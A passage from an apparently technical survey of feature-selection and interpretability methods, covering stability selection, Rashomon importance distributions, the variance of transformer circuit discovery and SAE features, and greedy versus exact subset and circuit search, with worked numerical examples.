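Only separation can break an exact tie. Two identical thermometers give equal readings in every resample, so the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) fit every resample equally well. Converting both readings to Fahrenheit, a kind of rewording, also keeps them equal. But suppose someone puts the second thermometer in ice, so it reads 0 while the first reads 10, and the target is 20. Fitting this record requires 10w₁ = 20, so (2, 0) is the only solution left.

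To explain an existing model, we don't need the target, because the model's output for these readings already distinguishes the three pairs.

Separation is also an efficient way to resolve near-ties. Suppose the second thermometer has a random error with standard deviation s, and the target has noise with standard deviation σ. With n records, the standard error of the second thermometer's weight is about

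σ / (s√n).

For σ = 1, s = 0.1 and 100 records, the standard error is 1, so it is hard to tell a weight of 0 from a weight of 1. Deliberately making the readings differ by ten times as much reduces the standard error to 0.1. Without that change, reaching the same precision would take 10,000 records.

Pairs of prompts can separate factors in the same way. In "The book on the table", both nouns are singular, so a language model could choose a singular verb by following either the subject or the nearest noun. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) pairs this phrase with "The books on the table", which changes only the subject, and measures how far the model's preference for singular verbs shifts. A model that followed the nearest noun would show no shift, because "table" is singular in both.

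Some explanations fit equally well whatever inputs are chosen. The negated digit detector is one example, and detecting it requires a second task or labels for the digits themselves.

### Keeping the inputs that survive resampling

Resampling cannot break exact ties, but it can remove inputs that a method selected by luck. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, add it to an existing selection method, such as the lasso:

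1. Draw a random half of the records.
2. Run the selection method on that half and note which inputs it selects.
3. Repeat this about 100 times.
4. Keep the inputs that appear in at least a share π of the runs.

If the method selects q of the p inputs on average, the expected number of irrelevant inputs that pass is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p).

With 1,000 inputs, 20 selections per run and a threshold of 0.9, the limit is 400 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.5. Either lowering the threshold to 0.6 or selecting 40 inputs per run would raise the limit to 2.

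To derive the bound, suppose that the method selects each irrelevant input with a probability of at most q/p, which is 0.02 here. Two halves with no records in common are independent, so the probability that both runs select the same irrelevant input is at most 0.02² = 0.0004. An input selected in at least 90 per cent of all runs is missed in at most 10 per cent of them, so at most 20 per cent of the pairs contain a miss, and both halves select the input in at least 80 per cent of pairs. For an irrelevant input, the share of pairs in which both halves select it averages at most 0.0004, so the probability that this share reaches 0.8 is at most 0.0004 / 0.8 = 0.0005. Over 1,000 inputs, the expected number of irrelevant inputs that reach the 90 per cent threshold is therefore at most 0.5.

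The limit of q/p depends on two assumptions. The first, a mild one, is that the method selects irrelevant inputs no more often than random guessing would. The second is that the irrelevant inputs are interchangeable, so that the method is equally likely to select any of them. Interchangeability is not guaranteed in real data, although Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the bound held up well in their examples.

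Shah and Samworth removed the need for these assumptions in *Variable selection with error control* (2011). Their version always draws the halves in pairs, and the two halves of a pair share no records. The bound holds even with a single pair. It limits the number of inputs that pass despite a low chance of selection in a single run, whether or not they are irrelevant. If "low" means at most 2 per cent, the limit in the example is again 0.5. The guarantee does not cover irrelevant inputs that the method selects often.

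Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested stability selection on 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2, with measurements of 4,088 genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so the shuffled genes carried no information about vitamin production. With the lasso alone, only three of the six stood out from the shuffled genes, and when the penalty was chosen by cross-validation, the lasso also selected 14 shuffled genes. When they ranked genes by how often the lasso selected them, at least four of the six stood out. A "randomised lasso", which also varies each gene's penalty at random from run to run, ranked all six above every shuffled gene. The six came from the 200 genes most strongly associated with vitamin production, so weaker signals might be harder to find.

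### Near-duplicates split the vote

Stability selection can discard both of two near-duplicates even when one of them would be the best input to keep. If two thermometers are equally accurate, the lasso tends to select whichever better fits the half of the records used in that run. Each thermometer is therefore selected in about half of the runs, and both fall below a threshold of 0.9. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would keep both, but the bound on false selections is infinite at 0.5.

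Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved that this happens in a simple case. The outcome depends on a hidden variable Z and, slightly less strongly, on an observed input. The analyst has two equally good measurements of Z. As the sample grows, the first two inputs that the lasso selects are almost always one measurement of Z and the weaker input. The share of runs that select each measurement therefore approaches one half, while the share that select the weaker input approaches 1. Stability selection ranks the weaker input first, although either measurement would predict the outcome better. With ten equally good measurements, each would be selected in only about a tenth of runs.

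The proposed remedy is to group similar inputs and count the runs in which the method selects at least one member of a group. The method then selects at least one of the two measurements in nearly every run, and the bound on false selections still applies, but to groups instead of single inputs. The analyst must know the groups in advance or estimate them from the data.

For prediction, Faletto and Bien replace each group with an average of its members. The best weights are inversely proportional to the measurements' error variances. If two thermometers have error variances of 0.01 and 0.04, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Averaging improves the prediction, but an analyst cannot use it to find out which thermometer an existing model uses.

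### Resampling a whole set of good models

Stability selection examines one fitted model per resample. The Rashomon Importance Distribution (RID), which Donnelly and colleagues developed because the range of reliance was so unstable, examines every good model in each resample. It has five steps:

1. Draw several hundred bootstrap samples, each made by drawing records with replacement until the sample is as large as the original data set.
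2. Find the Rashomon set for each sample.
3. Measure how much every model in the set relies on a given input.
4. For each sample and each value k, calculate the share of models whose reliance is at most k.
5. Average these shares over the samples.

RID gives every bootstrap sample equal weight, however many good models it produces. Suppose one sample has ten good models, none of which relies on a particular input, and another has 10,000, all of which do. RID gives a probability of one half that a good model relies on the input, whereas pooling the models would give 99.9 per cent.

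In tests on artificial data, RID and four simpler methods all separated the relevant inputs from the irrelevant ones perfectly. A harder test was whether the range of importance calculated from one data set would contain the importance calculated from the true process on new data. RID's ranges did so about 95 per cent of the time, while each alternative failed almost completely for at least one input. RID's ranges were also more consistent across independent data sets. Their median Jaccard index on noisy data was 0.69, compared with less than 0.55 for two measures that use a single Rashomon set.

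Donnelly and colleagues then looked for genes that predict how active HIV is in infected cells. They found a 78.4 per cent probability that the gene LINC00486, which nobody had linked to HIV before, had positive importance. The older range of reliance included zero in 96.2 per cent of the bootstrap samples, so researchers using it would rarely have identified this gene. The 78.4 per cent describes the gene's importance in good decision trees, not the probability that it affects HIV. Establishing whether it does would require an experiment that changes the gene's activity.

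RID does not resolve an exact tie. For two identical thermometers, every bootstrap sample has the same line of equally good weights, so the distribution stays wide however many samples there are, which accurately reflects what the data leave undetermined. The method also works only for types of model whose Rashomon sets researchers can compute, mainly sparse decision trees and linear models.

### Circuits from resampled prompts

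Circuit discovery is also a kind of selection. Researchers score the edges of a network's graph on many prompts, average the scores and keep the highest-scoring edges. An edge's exact score is the change in the output when researchers replace the edge's value with its value from a corrupted prompt, such as "The books on the table". Computing exact scores requires two runs of the network for every edge and prompt, so most researchers use gradients to estimate them. A common method, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the original and the corrupted prompt.

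Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuits vary. They used GPT-2 small, Llama 3.2 1B and a version of the Llama model trained to follow instructions. The three tasks were indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, and predicting a year later than one in the prompt. They repeated circuit discovery on 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts, on new data sets for the same tasks, and on paraphrased prompts. Circuit error is again the share of cases in which the circuit disagrees with the full model.

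| Change to the data | Average Jaccard index | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New data sets for the same task | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

A Jaccard index of 0.561 means that two circuits with 100 edges each share about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples.

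The rows are not fully comparable. The researchers did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, and circuits for that task had errors of around 0.75 in the instruction-trained Llama model. Omitting that task may explain much of the low error in the last row. Bootstrap samples also gave much less agreement than new data sets, which is surprising because average scores from two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as those from two fresh samples of the same size. Another difference, perhaps in the size of the data sets, probably contributed.

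Part of the instability comes from the network itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact score of a typical edge had a standard deviation of about half its mean across prompts. With gradient estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces these to about 5 and 10 per cent of the mean. But many edges may score close to the cut-off, and small errors would then be enough to change which ones are selected, as they changed which genes made the breast cancer lists.

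Small circuits also make the Jaccard index very sensitive to a change in a single edge. Replacing one edge in a circuit of six lowers the index to 5/7, or about 0.71, which is below the suggested minimum. The actual differences were larger for indirect object identification in the instruction-trained model. Seven reasonable settings of the discovery method gave circuits with 3 to 12 edges, and one circuit with nine edges shared only one with the median circuit, which had six.

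These circuits were also poor copies of the model, with errors of about 0.7 or more, so they are weak evidence that a model has several good circuits for one task. Méloux and colleagues note that instability alone does not prove non-identifiability. Some of the instability in GPT-2 and Llama may come from small samples or inaccurate estimates, unlike the exact ties in the hand-built XOR network.

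### A better score for each edge

More accurate estimates should help if the estimates are part of the problem. Wu and colleagues propose a scoring rule called CEAP, which uses the same information as EAP-IG. Both methods move the input from the corrupted prompt to the original in small steps. EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in an edge's activation, whereas CEAP multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step, then adds the results.

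Suppose there are two steps. The activation on edge A rises by 1 in the first step, when the gradient is 2, and stays the same in the second, when the gradient is 0. The activation on edge B rises by 0.5 in each step, with a constant gradient of 1.5.

| | Actual effect on the output | EAP-IG | CEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge A | 2 | 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1 | 2 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2 |
| Edge B | 1.5 | 1 × (1.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1.5 | 1.5 × 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.5 |

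EAP-IG ranks the edges in the wrong order because it gives weight to a gradient at a point where the activation on edge A is no longer changing. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate contributions, the exact version of CEAP always ranks edges correctly, while EAP-IG can fail to. Real networks also combine contributions in other ways, which the proof doesn't cover.

The comparison used four GPT-2 and Pythia models, the same three tasks, and four samples of 1,000 prompts per task. The circuits from CEAP overlapped with one another at least as much as those from EAP-IG did. They also reproduced the models' behaviour about as well, so the improvement did not come from selecting stable but irrelevant edges.

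Some of the variation between prompts comes from the way faithfulness is measured. Wu and colleagues divide the circuit's effect on the output by the full model's effect. If the full model's effect is 0.5 and the circuit's is 0.48, the error is 4 per cent. If the full model's effect is 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.021, the difference is still 0.02 but the error is 2,000 per cent. In their experiments, the full model's effect was usually very small on prompts with extremely poor scores, so a bad score on one prompt does not mean the circuit has missed something important.

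### Different wording, different circuits

With CEAP, circuits still differed between prompt templates, the fixed sentence patterns that researchers fill with different words. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, written with several templates. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also differed clearly between templates in Pythia-160M and in the other two tasks.

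This seems to conflict with the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. However, they did not paraphrase prompts for subject-verb agreement, and they averaged the scores over a whole data set before selecting a circuit. A stable average can hide systematic differences between prompts. If half of the prompts in every data set used circuit A and half used circuit B, the averages would produce a similar mixture of A and B each time, even though no prompt used that mixture.

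Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the same task can appear in an unlimited number of templates. A circuit that works on familiar templates may fail on a new one. In one example, changing a circuit to encourage plural verbs made singular verbs more likely, because the circuit came from a different prompt. These results concern small models and simple tasks, so larger models may reuse circuits across templates more often.

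Wu and colleagues tested whether weight-sparse training leads a model to use one circuit for all templates, since a model with few connections might have to. The sparse models they tested, which Gao and colleagues had trained on computer code, still used different circuits for different templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more as the number of nonzero weights fell, but the overlap between circuits for different tasks increased by a comparable amount. The network may have reused the same few neurons for several separate procedures. Without the comparison between tasks, the increase could have been mistaken for a merging of circuits.

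Rewording sometimes changes the model's answer as well as its circuit. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* examines models that score a language model's answers in place of human judges. Paraphrases and other small changes that kept the meaning could reverse which of two answers a model preferred. The altered inputs activated clearly different SAE features, although the difference was almost invisible in the raw activations. Suppressing or correcting these features greatly reduced the number of wrong preferences. An explanation that stayed the same under rewording would be wrong here, because the behaviour it explains has changed.

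### Training SAEs on different text

An SAE's features depend on the text that researchers feed to the language model to collect activations. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that features become unstable when this text is unlike the text the model was trained on. So they had each model generate text for training its SAEs, prompted only with the marker that opens a document. For each type of text, they trained two TopK SAEs with different seeds and counted the features that matched between the two with a similarity of at least 0.7. The other three types of text in the table are collections of instructions and answers, and the Pythia models had not been trained to follow instructions.

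| Text | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | 71.5% | 29.1% |
| Alpaca | 71.4% | 22.3% |
| Open-Instruct | 71.3% | 22.1% |
| FLAN | 61.1% | 12.8% |

The model's own text gave the highest agreement, but for the smaller model its lead over Alpaca and Open-Instruct is too small to mean much with only two seeds.

On GPT-2, Gemma 2B and three Llama models, SAEs trained on The Pile, a large public collection of ordinary text, always agreed even more than those trained on the model's own text. The difference ranged from less than 0.1 to almost 4 percentage points. One likely reason is that the generated text was less varied. For example, only 0.4 per cent of Gemma's vocabulary ever appeared as the first token of a generated text.

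The training text that produced the most agreement between seeds was not always the best by other measures of quality. Cho and colleagues also counted "fake features", which are active on more than 10 per cent of random token sequences. SAEs trained on the model's own text had fewer of these in five of seven models. Simple classifiers using features from these SAEs were the most accurate in 12 of 18 comparisons.

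An SAE's features also depend on how researchers sample activations from the same text. Ghosh and colleagues compared random sampling with farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly adds the activation farthest from those already chosen. Random samples gave better reconstructions and better results on most tests that edit a model's behaviour. Farthest-point samples gave features that were easier to describe automatically in 79 per cent of comparisons. Farthest-point samples contain a higher proportion of unusual activations than the original data, so training an SAE on them is in effect a different problem.

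Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data and one trained on all of it will converge on the same features as the data grow. Both must have the same training objective, and the average loss in each sample must approach the average over all possible activations. Training must come close to the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of its features. The last condition assumes that the features are identifiable, so the proof does not show that they are. Farthest-point sampling breaks the condition on the average loss, because it gives rare activations too much weight.

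### The cost of repetition, and stable mistakes

Repeated fitting is practical for simple models. When the data have more inputs than records, fitting a lasso to half of the records takes roughly a quarter as long as fitting it to all of them, so 100 such fits take about as long as 25 full fits. Meinshausen and Bühlmann estimate that this is about three times the computation of ordinary tenfold cross-validation. Training 100 SAEs on hundreds of millions of tokens each is much less practical, and so is scoring every edge in a large network exactly.

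The choice of what to change is also an assumption. The HIV study used cells from only two donors. Resampling the cells can show whether a result depends on a few unusual cells, but not whether it would hold for a third donor. Researchers studying circuits have to decide how to corrupt the prompts. Méloux and colleagues did this partly by adding random noise, and in GPT-2 small the overlap between circuits was most erratic at a noise level of about 0.2. The circuit that responds to a slight disturbance may not be the same circuit that responds to a large one, so researchers who use different noise levels are asking different questions about the network.

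Separation has a similar limitation. If two factors always occurred together in training, an input that separates them is unlike anything the model has seen. The test then shows how the model treats unusual inputs, which may matter a great deal if those inputs can occur in practice, as when a thermometer breaks, and very little if they never do.

High stability can also come from a consistent bias. A method that always selected the first 100 inputs in alphabetical order would have a Jaccard index of 1. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the stability and accuracy of real methods. It used the health records of 11.8 million patients with opioid prescriptions, 1.16 per cent of whom had opioid use disorder. Each method ranked 1,908 diagnosis codes, and a transformer (the type of network behind most language models)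 predicted the disorder from the top-ranked codes. Higher scores in the last column are better.

| Method | Jaccard index, top 100 | Jaccard index, top 300 | Accuracy score with 300 codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient sensitivity | 0.983 | 0.984 | 0.247 |
| Recurrence enrichment | 0.950 | 0.898 | 0.191 |
| Boosted trees | 0.765 | 0.786 | 0.228 |
| Elastic net | 0.689 | 0.684 | 0.189 |

Recurrence enrichment ranks codes by how much more often they appear in patients with the disorder. It was much more stable than boosted trees but less accurate. With 500 codes, it also scored lower than the elastic net (0.191 versus 0.216). The transformer scored 0.458 with all 1,908 codes, so every selection lost a lot of information.

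Gradient sensitivity looks like the ideal method, since it was both the most stable and the most accurate. Its formula suggests a less flattering reason for the stability. The method starts with a model that predicts the same probability r for everyone, where r is the share of patients with the disorder. If x measures how often a code appears in a patient's records, the patient adds r·x to the code's score without the disorder and (1 − r)·x with it. A share 1 − r of the patients are in the first group and a share r in the second, so the total is proportional to

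r(1 − r) × (the average x with the disorder + the average x without it).

The formula adds the two averages instead of comparing them, so it mainly ranks codes by how common they are. A code that averages 0.5 in both groups scores 1.0 although it does not distinguish them, while a code that averages 0.3 in patients with the disorder and 0 in everyone else scores only 0.3. With millions of patients, the frequency of a code hardly changes from one resample to the next, which would explain the near-perfect stability. Common codes evidently helped the transformer, but a high place in this ranking is not evidence that a diagnosis is linked to opioid use disorder.

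## Does a non-greedy search find better or more stable features?

A ranking that scores diagnosis codes one at a time ignores overlap between them, so it may rank two common codes highly even if they carry the same information. Greedy selection accounts for this overlap by choosing each feature as the best addition to those already chosen, but it never revises an earlier choice. A non-greedy search compares whole sets of features, which usually takes much more computation. The reported gains are large for some circuits and small for regression inputs and neurons.

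### One procedure with several names

Forward stepwise selection, the classic greedy method in regression, starts with no inputs. At each step it adds the input that most reduces the squared error and refits all the weights.

Matching pursuit does the same for sparse codes. The candidates are the features in a dictionary, and the target is a single activation. Each step finds the feature whose dot product with the unexplained part of the activation is largest in absolute value, then subtracts that feature's contribution. A version called orthogonal matching pursuit also refits the earlier coefficients after every step.

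A greedy decision tree splits the data on whichever input best separates the outcomes, then splits each part in the same way without revising the first split. Circuits can be built by adding parts or by removing them. *LAWFUL* (2026) starts with an empty circuit and repeatedly adds the component that brings it closest to the full network. ACDC, a widely used method by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the full network. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes ACDC as testing each edge in turn and removing it if the output changes by less than a set threshold.

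### How the first choice shapes the rest

Suppose that y = x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are independent and each has variance 1. A third input, x₃, is y plus noise with variance 0.5. On its own, x₁ or x₂ explains half of the variance of y. For x₃ the share is

R² = 2² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.8,

so forward selection takes x₃ first. The next step adds x₁ or x₂, which are equally good. With x₁, the best fit is

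y ≈ ⅓x₁ + ⅔x₃,

and it leaves one sixth of the variance unexplained. The pair x₁ and x₂ leaves none, but forward selection can't reach that pair once it has chosen x₃.

If we allow a third input, forward selection adds x₂ and the fit becomes perfect. The weight of x₃ then drops to zero, even though x₃ was selected first. Anyone who treated the order of selection as an order of importance would rank the only useless input highest. Backward elimination avoids this mistake in this case, because removing x₃ from the full set does not worsen the fit.

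Matching pursuit can go wrong in the same way on the activation (2, 1) from the earlier example. Its dot products with "French", "legal text" and "contract" are 2, 1 and about 2.12, so the search starts with "contract". After refitting, "French" and "contract" together reconstruct the activation exactly. If the network had added two units of "French" to one of "legal text", the reconstruction error would still be zero, so we couldn't use it to detect the mistake.

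With decision trees, the loss from greedy search can be much larger. Let the outcome be the XOR of two inputs, with all four combinations equally common, and let a third input randomly match the outcome 60 per cent of the time. Splitting on either of the first two inputs alone gains nothing, so a greedy tree starts with the third. After one more level of splits, the tree is still right only 60 per cent of the time. A tree of the same depth that uses the first two inputs is always right.

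### When greedy search is provably correct

Greedy search finds the right features if they overlap little enough. Suppose that an activation is a sum of k features of length 1, that the largest coefficient has absolute size c, and that no two features in the dictionary have an overlap above μ. The feature with the largest coefficient has a dot product with the activation of at least

c − (k − 1)μc,

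because each of the other k − 1 features can cancel at most μc. A feature that is not in the sum has a dot product of at most kμc. Matching pursuit therefore starts with a correct feature if 1 − (k − 1)μ > kμ, which is the same as

μ < 1/(2k − 1).

After refitting, the remainder is again a sum of the same k features, so the argument also applies to every later step of orthogonal matching pursuit.

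This is the same coherence condition that guarantees a unique sparse code, so when it holds, greedy search finds the only code with k features or fewer. The regression example fails the condition because x₃ has a correlation of 0.63 with both x₁ and x₂, and the limit for two features is 1/3. The condition is also too strict for SAEs of realistic size to meet. Greedy search may still succeed on them, but this result doesn't guarantee it.

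Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, call a test of a circuit's faithfulness monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail. They prove that, with such a test, one pass of greedy deletion produces a circuit that would fail if any component or group of components were removed. If a group could be removed without the circuit failing, so could each member on its own, and the pass would already have deleted it.

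Without this condition, greedy deletion can keep more components than necessary, as their toy network shows. The network's output is the XOR of six components with values x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂, and a constant 0. Equal values cancel in pairs, so the output is always x₂. Greedy deletion removes the constant and then stops with five components, because removing any one of them changes the output. The first component alone would have been enough. The test is not monotonic here, since that component passes alone but fails when we add a component equal to x₁.

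A test can be made monotonic by requiring the circuit to match the network over a continuous range of inputs, whatever values from that range the disabled components take. The proof also needs a condition on how those values combine. Checking such requirements is slow. On small networks that recognise handwritten digits, certifying the match over the inputs alone took about ten minutes per circuit, while testing sampled inputs took a third of a second. However, only 19 per cent of the circuits found using sampled inputs were reliable over the whole range.

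A faithful circuit may not be the smallest one, even if no part of it can be removed. To look for the smallest, Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every faithful circuit must include at least one. The smallest selection that includes a member of every blocking set is the smallest faithful circuit. Listing only the blocking sets with up to three components gives a lower limit on its size. In some runs the greedy circuit was already at that limit, so no search could have found a smaller one.

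*LAWFUL* uses a partial remedy that takes less computation. After adding components greedily, it tries deleting them in eight random orders and keeps the smallest resulting circuit. It breaks ties between components by a fixed order, which makes the circuit repeatable but is not a reason to prefer that circuit over others.

### Searching all subsets of inputs

Best-subset selection looks for the lowest squared error among all sets of at most k inputs. No known method solves this efficiently in every case, and standard software long stopped at about 30 candidate inputs. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, rewrote the problem for mixed-integer solvers, which handle continuous and whole-number variables together. Each input has a weight βᵢ and a switch zᵢ that is either 0 or 1:

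minimise ‖y − Xβ‖², with −Mzᵢ ≤ βᵢ ≤ Mzᵢ and z₁ + … + z_p ≤ k.

X is the table of input values, p is the number of inputs, and M is a number at least as large as any weight in the best solution. Setting a switch to 0 forces its weight to 0.

The solver saves time by ruling out many subsets at once. No subset without x₁ can fit better than all the other inputs together. In the example above, those inputs are x₂ and x₃, which leave one sixth of the variance unexplained. Once the solver finds that x₁ and x₂ leave none unexplained, it can discard every subset that lacks x₁. Real solvers use more elaborate bounds, which also show how far the current answer could be from the best one if the search stops early.

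Bertsimas and colleagues found provably best subsets in minutes for problems with hundreds of inputs and thousands of records. With thousands of inputs and about a hundred records, they found near-optimal subsets in minutes but needed hours to prove optimality. They also reported that their method predicted better than the lasso (the absolute-value penalty discussed earlier) and other common methods.

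### Why the best fit may predict worse

*Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2017) repeated those simulations with noisier data and reached a less favourable conclusion. Bertsimas and colleagues had used signal-to-noise ratios of about 2 to 10, where the ratio is the variance of the predictable part of the outcome divided by the variance of the noise. At a ratio of 2, a perfect model explains two thirds of the variance, which Hastie and colleagues consider rare in practice. They think 20 per cent may be more typical of noisy observational data, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.25.

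At low signal-to-noise ratios, the lasso predicted better than best-subset selection. With 100 records and ten inputs, best-subset selection became the better predictor at a ratio of about 1.22, where a perfect model explains 55 per cent of the variance. With 500 records and 100 inputs, it did so at about 0.42, where a perfect model explains 30 per cent. With 1,000 inputs and at most 100 records, it often did not overtake the lasso even at a ratio of 6.

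This is because an exact search compares more subsets, so it is more likely to find one that happens to fit the noise. Best-subset selection then gives the chosen inputs their full weights, while the lasso shrinks its weights towards zero. Shrinkage does harm when the signal is clear, because it makes real effects look too small. A relaxed version of the lasso, which uses a separate validation set to choose how much of the shrinkage to undo, did best overall.

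Best-subset selection and forward selection performed about equally well throughout. Forward selection had looked much worse in the earlier paper by Bertsimas and colleagues, apparently because they chose its number of inputs with a formula instead of validation data. With 500 records and 100 inputs, best-subset selection took about two hours to find subsets of every size up to 50, while forward selection took 0.8 seconds and the lasso took 0.009 seconds.

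This comparison only partly tests exact search, because Hastie and colleagues allowed the solver three minutes per subset size, and with 100 inputs it proved only about 18 of the 50 subsets optimal. They also measured prediction rather than whether a method chose the correct inputs, which matters more for an explanation. In the example with x₃, forward selection chooses three inputs that predict perfectly, although one of them is useless.

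Exact search does not make the selection stable either. Hastie and colleagues point out that the predictions of both best-subset and forward selection jump when a small change in the data changes which subset is selected. The lasso's predictions change smoothly, but the inputs it selects can still switch, as in the example of the two thermometers.

### Choosing neurons and SAE features

The same question arises in looking for the neurons that represent a known property, such as whether a text is in French. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, trained classifiers that could use at most k neurons. Their exact method chooses the neurons and the classifier's weights together, and uses bounds to prove that no other choice has a lower training loss. They compared it with simple rankings of neurons on over 100 properties in seven Pythia models. The scores here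 are F1, from 0 to 1.

| How the neurons were chosen | One neuron | Eight neurons | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 s |
| Largest difference between class averages | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 s |
| Largest weights in a lasso-type classifier | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 s |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 s |

Exact search scored 0.012 higher than the simplest ranking with eight neurons, but no higher with one. The lasso-type ranking did slightly better than exact search in a seventh of the time. This is possible because the proof of optimality applies to the training loss, while the table shows performance on new data. The search also considered only the 50 neurons with the largest differences between class averages, which still allow about 537 million sets of eight, and it often hit its one-minute limit.

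Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, used exact search to find SAE features for 20 kinds of object in an image generator, then used those features to remove the objects from pictures or add them. One test averaged the success rate of removal with the share of other objects that survived. When Baker tuned the strength of the edit separately for each method, exact search scored 0.804 and a simple ranking scored 0.911. With an automatically chosen strength, they scored 0.830 and 0.833. Exact search was also slightly worse at adding objects.

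These results come from a single seed. A plausible reason exact search didn't help is that it finds the features that best detect an object, while the test measures the effect of changing them. A feature that is active whenever a horse appears may detect horses well and still have little effect on whether the generator draws one.

### Optimising all the edges of a circuit together

Non-greedy search has helped more with circuits. ACDC decides whether to keep each edge by the effect of removing it at that moment, so the result can depend on which edges have already been removed. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) gives every edge a number z between 0 and 1. At 1 the edge carries its normal activation, at 0 the activation from a corrupted prompt, and in between a mixture of the two. Gradient descent adjusts all the z values together to keep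 the output close to the full model's, while a penalty pushes most of them towards 0. A final step rounds each one to 0 or 1.

The table compares circuits for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small that each leave out 96.6 per cent of the edges. Divergence measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, and is 0 when they are identical. EAP, the predecessor of EAP-IG, estimates every edge's effect from a single gradient.

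| Method | Divergence, 200 prompts | Time | Divergence, 100,000 prompts | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | not run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Edge Pruning was faster than the greedy method here and found more faithful circuits. Its circuit matched the faithfulness of an ACDC circuit while using less than half as many edges. The advantage was small on two easier tasks, one of which used a single sentence template. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that judging edges separately is good enough when the task is simple.

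The method also works on much larger models. CodeLlama-13B has 3.9 million edges, far too many to test one by one. Edge Pruning found a circuit of 1,041 edges that evaluated logical expressions with 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 high-end processors.

Gradient descent can't prove that no better circuit exists, and its result still depends on the seed. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the method with 12 seeds on each of three tasks in GPT-2. The circuits were similarly faithful and small, but their pairwise Jaccard indices were mostly between 0.5 and 0.7. The experiment shows that a better search can still produce several different good circuits, but it did not include ACDC, so we can't tell from it which kind of search is more stable.

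### The best solution and its rivals

Exact search removes the arbitrariness that comes from the order in which an algorithm makes its choices, but it cannot remove ties in the data. When we select a single input, greedy and exact search are the same procedure, and both would sometimes pick a near-copy of the right input by chance. Even when Coker and colleagues found the exact best subset of the aphid features by scoring every candidate, another subset with no features in common scored nearly as well.

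The best models of two different types can also disagree. On the credit data described earlier, Rudin and colleagues report that an optimal-tree algorithm found a seven-leaf decision tree in 8.1 seconds. Its accuracy was about 72 per cent, similar to that of neural networks and boosted trees. The method from *Fast Sparse Classification for Generalized Linear and Additive Models* (2022), which speeds up subset search with bounds like those above, produced an 11-feature additive model in about 3 seconds, also with about 72 per cent accuracy. The tree predicts from combinations of inputs, while the additive model scores each input separately.

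Exact methods are therefore most informative when they also list the next-best subsets. With the mixed-integer formulation, an analyst can exclude the best subset by requiring that its k switches add up to at most k − 1. Solving the problem again then gives the second-best subset of k inputs, and repeating the step gives the third-best.

Decision trees can be searched faster. An optimal-tree algorithm minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a small penalty for each leaf, among trees up to a maximum depth. Once it has fixed the first split, it can solve the two sides separately and reuse solutions wherever the same subproblem recurs. Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues (2025) report in *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* that such algorithms typically take seconds on real data when the trees are small. Optimal trees also balance size and accuracy better than greedy ones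 on average.

Arslan and colleagues extend this approach to list the trees in order of quality. Suppose the two best subtrees on the left of a split have losses of 0.10 and 0.40, and the two best on the right have losses of 0.10 and 0.32. The best tree combines the best subtree from each side, for a total loss of 0.20. The next tree must replace one of these with the second-best subtree from the same side, which gives 0.42 or 0.50, so the algorithm outputs the tree with a loss of 0.42 and keeps the other for later. It never has to build the worse trees, which matters because ten features and four levels can allow more than 10¹² near-optimal trees. Listing up to a million trees took less than 10 seconds in most cases, even with five levels. The method requires yes-or-no inputs and eventually becomes impractical for deeper trees or larger data sets.

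The researchers then asked how many trees an analyst needs to judge which inputs matter. They left out each input in turn, listed the best trees again, and measured how much the losses had risen. They did this for 29 data sets, with 20 bootstrap samples of each, and used the ranking from the top 10,000 trees as the reference. Kendall's τ compares two full rankings, and a value of 0.7 means the rankings agree on the order of 85 per cent of the pairs of inputs.

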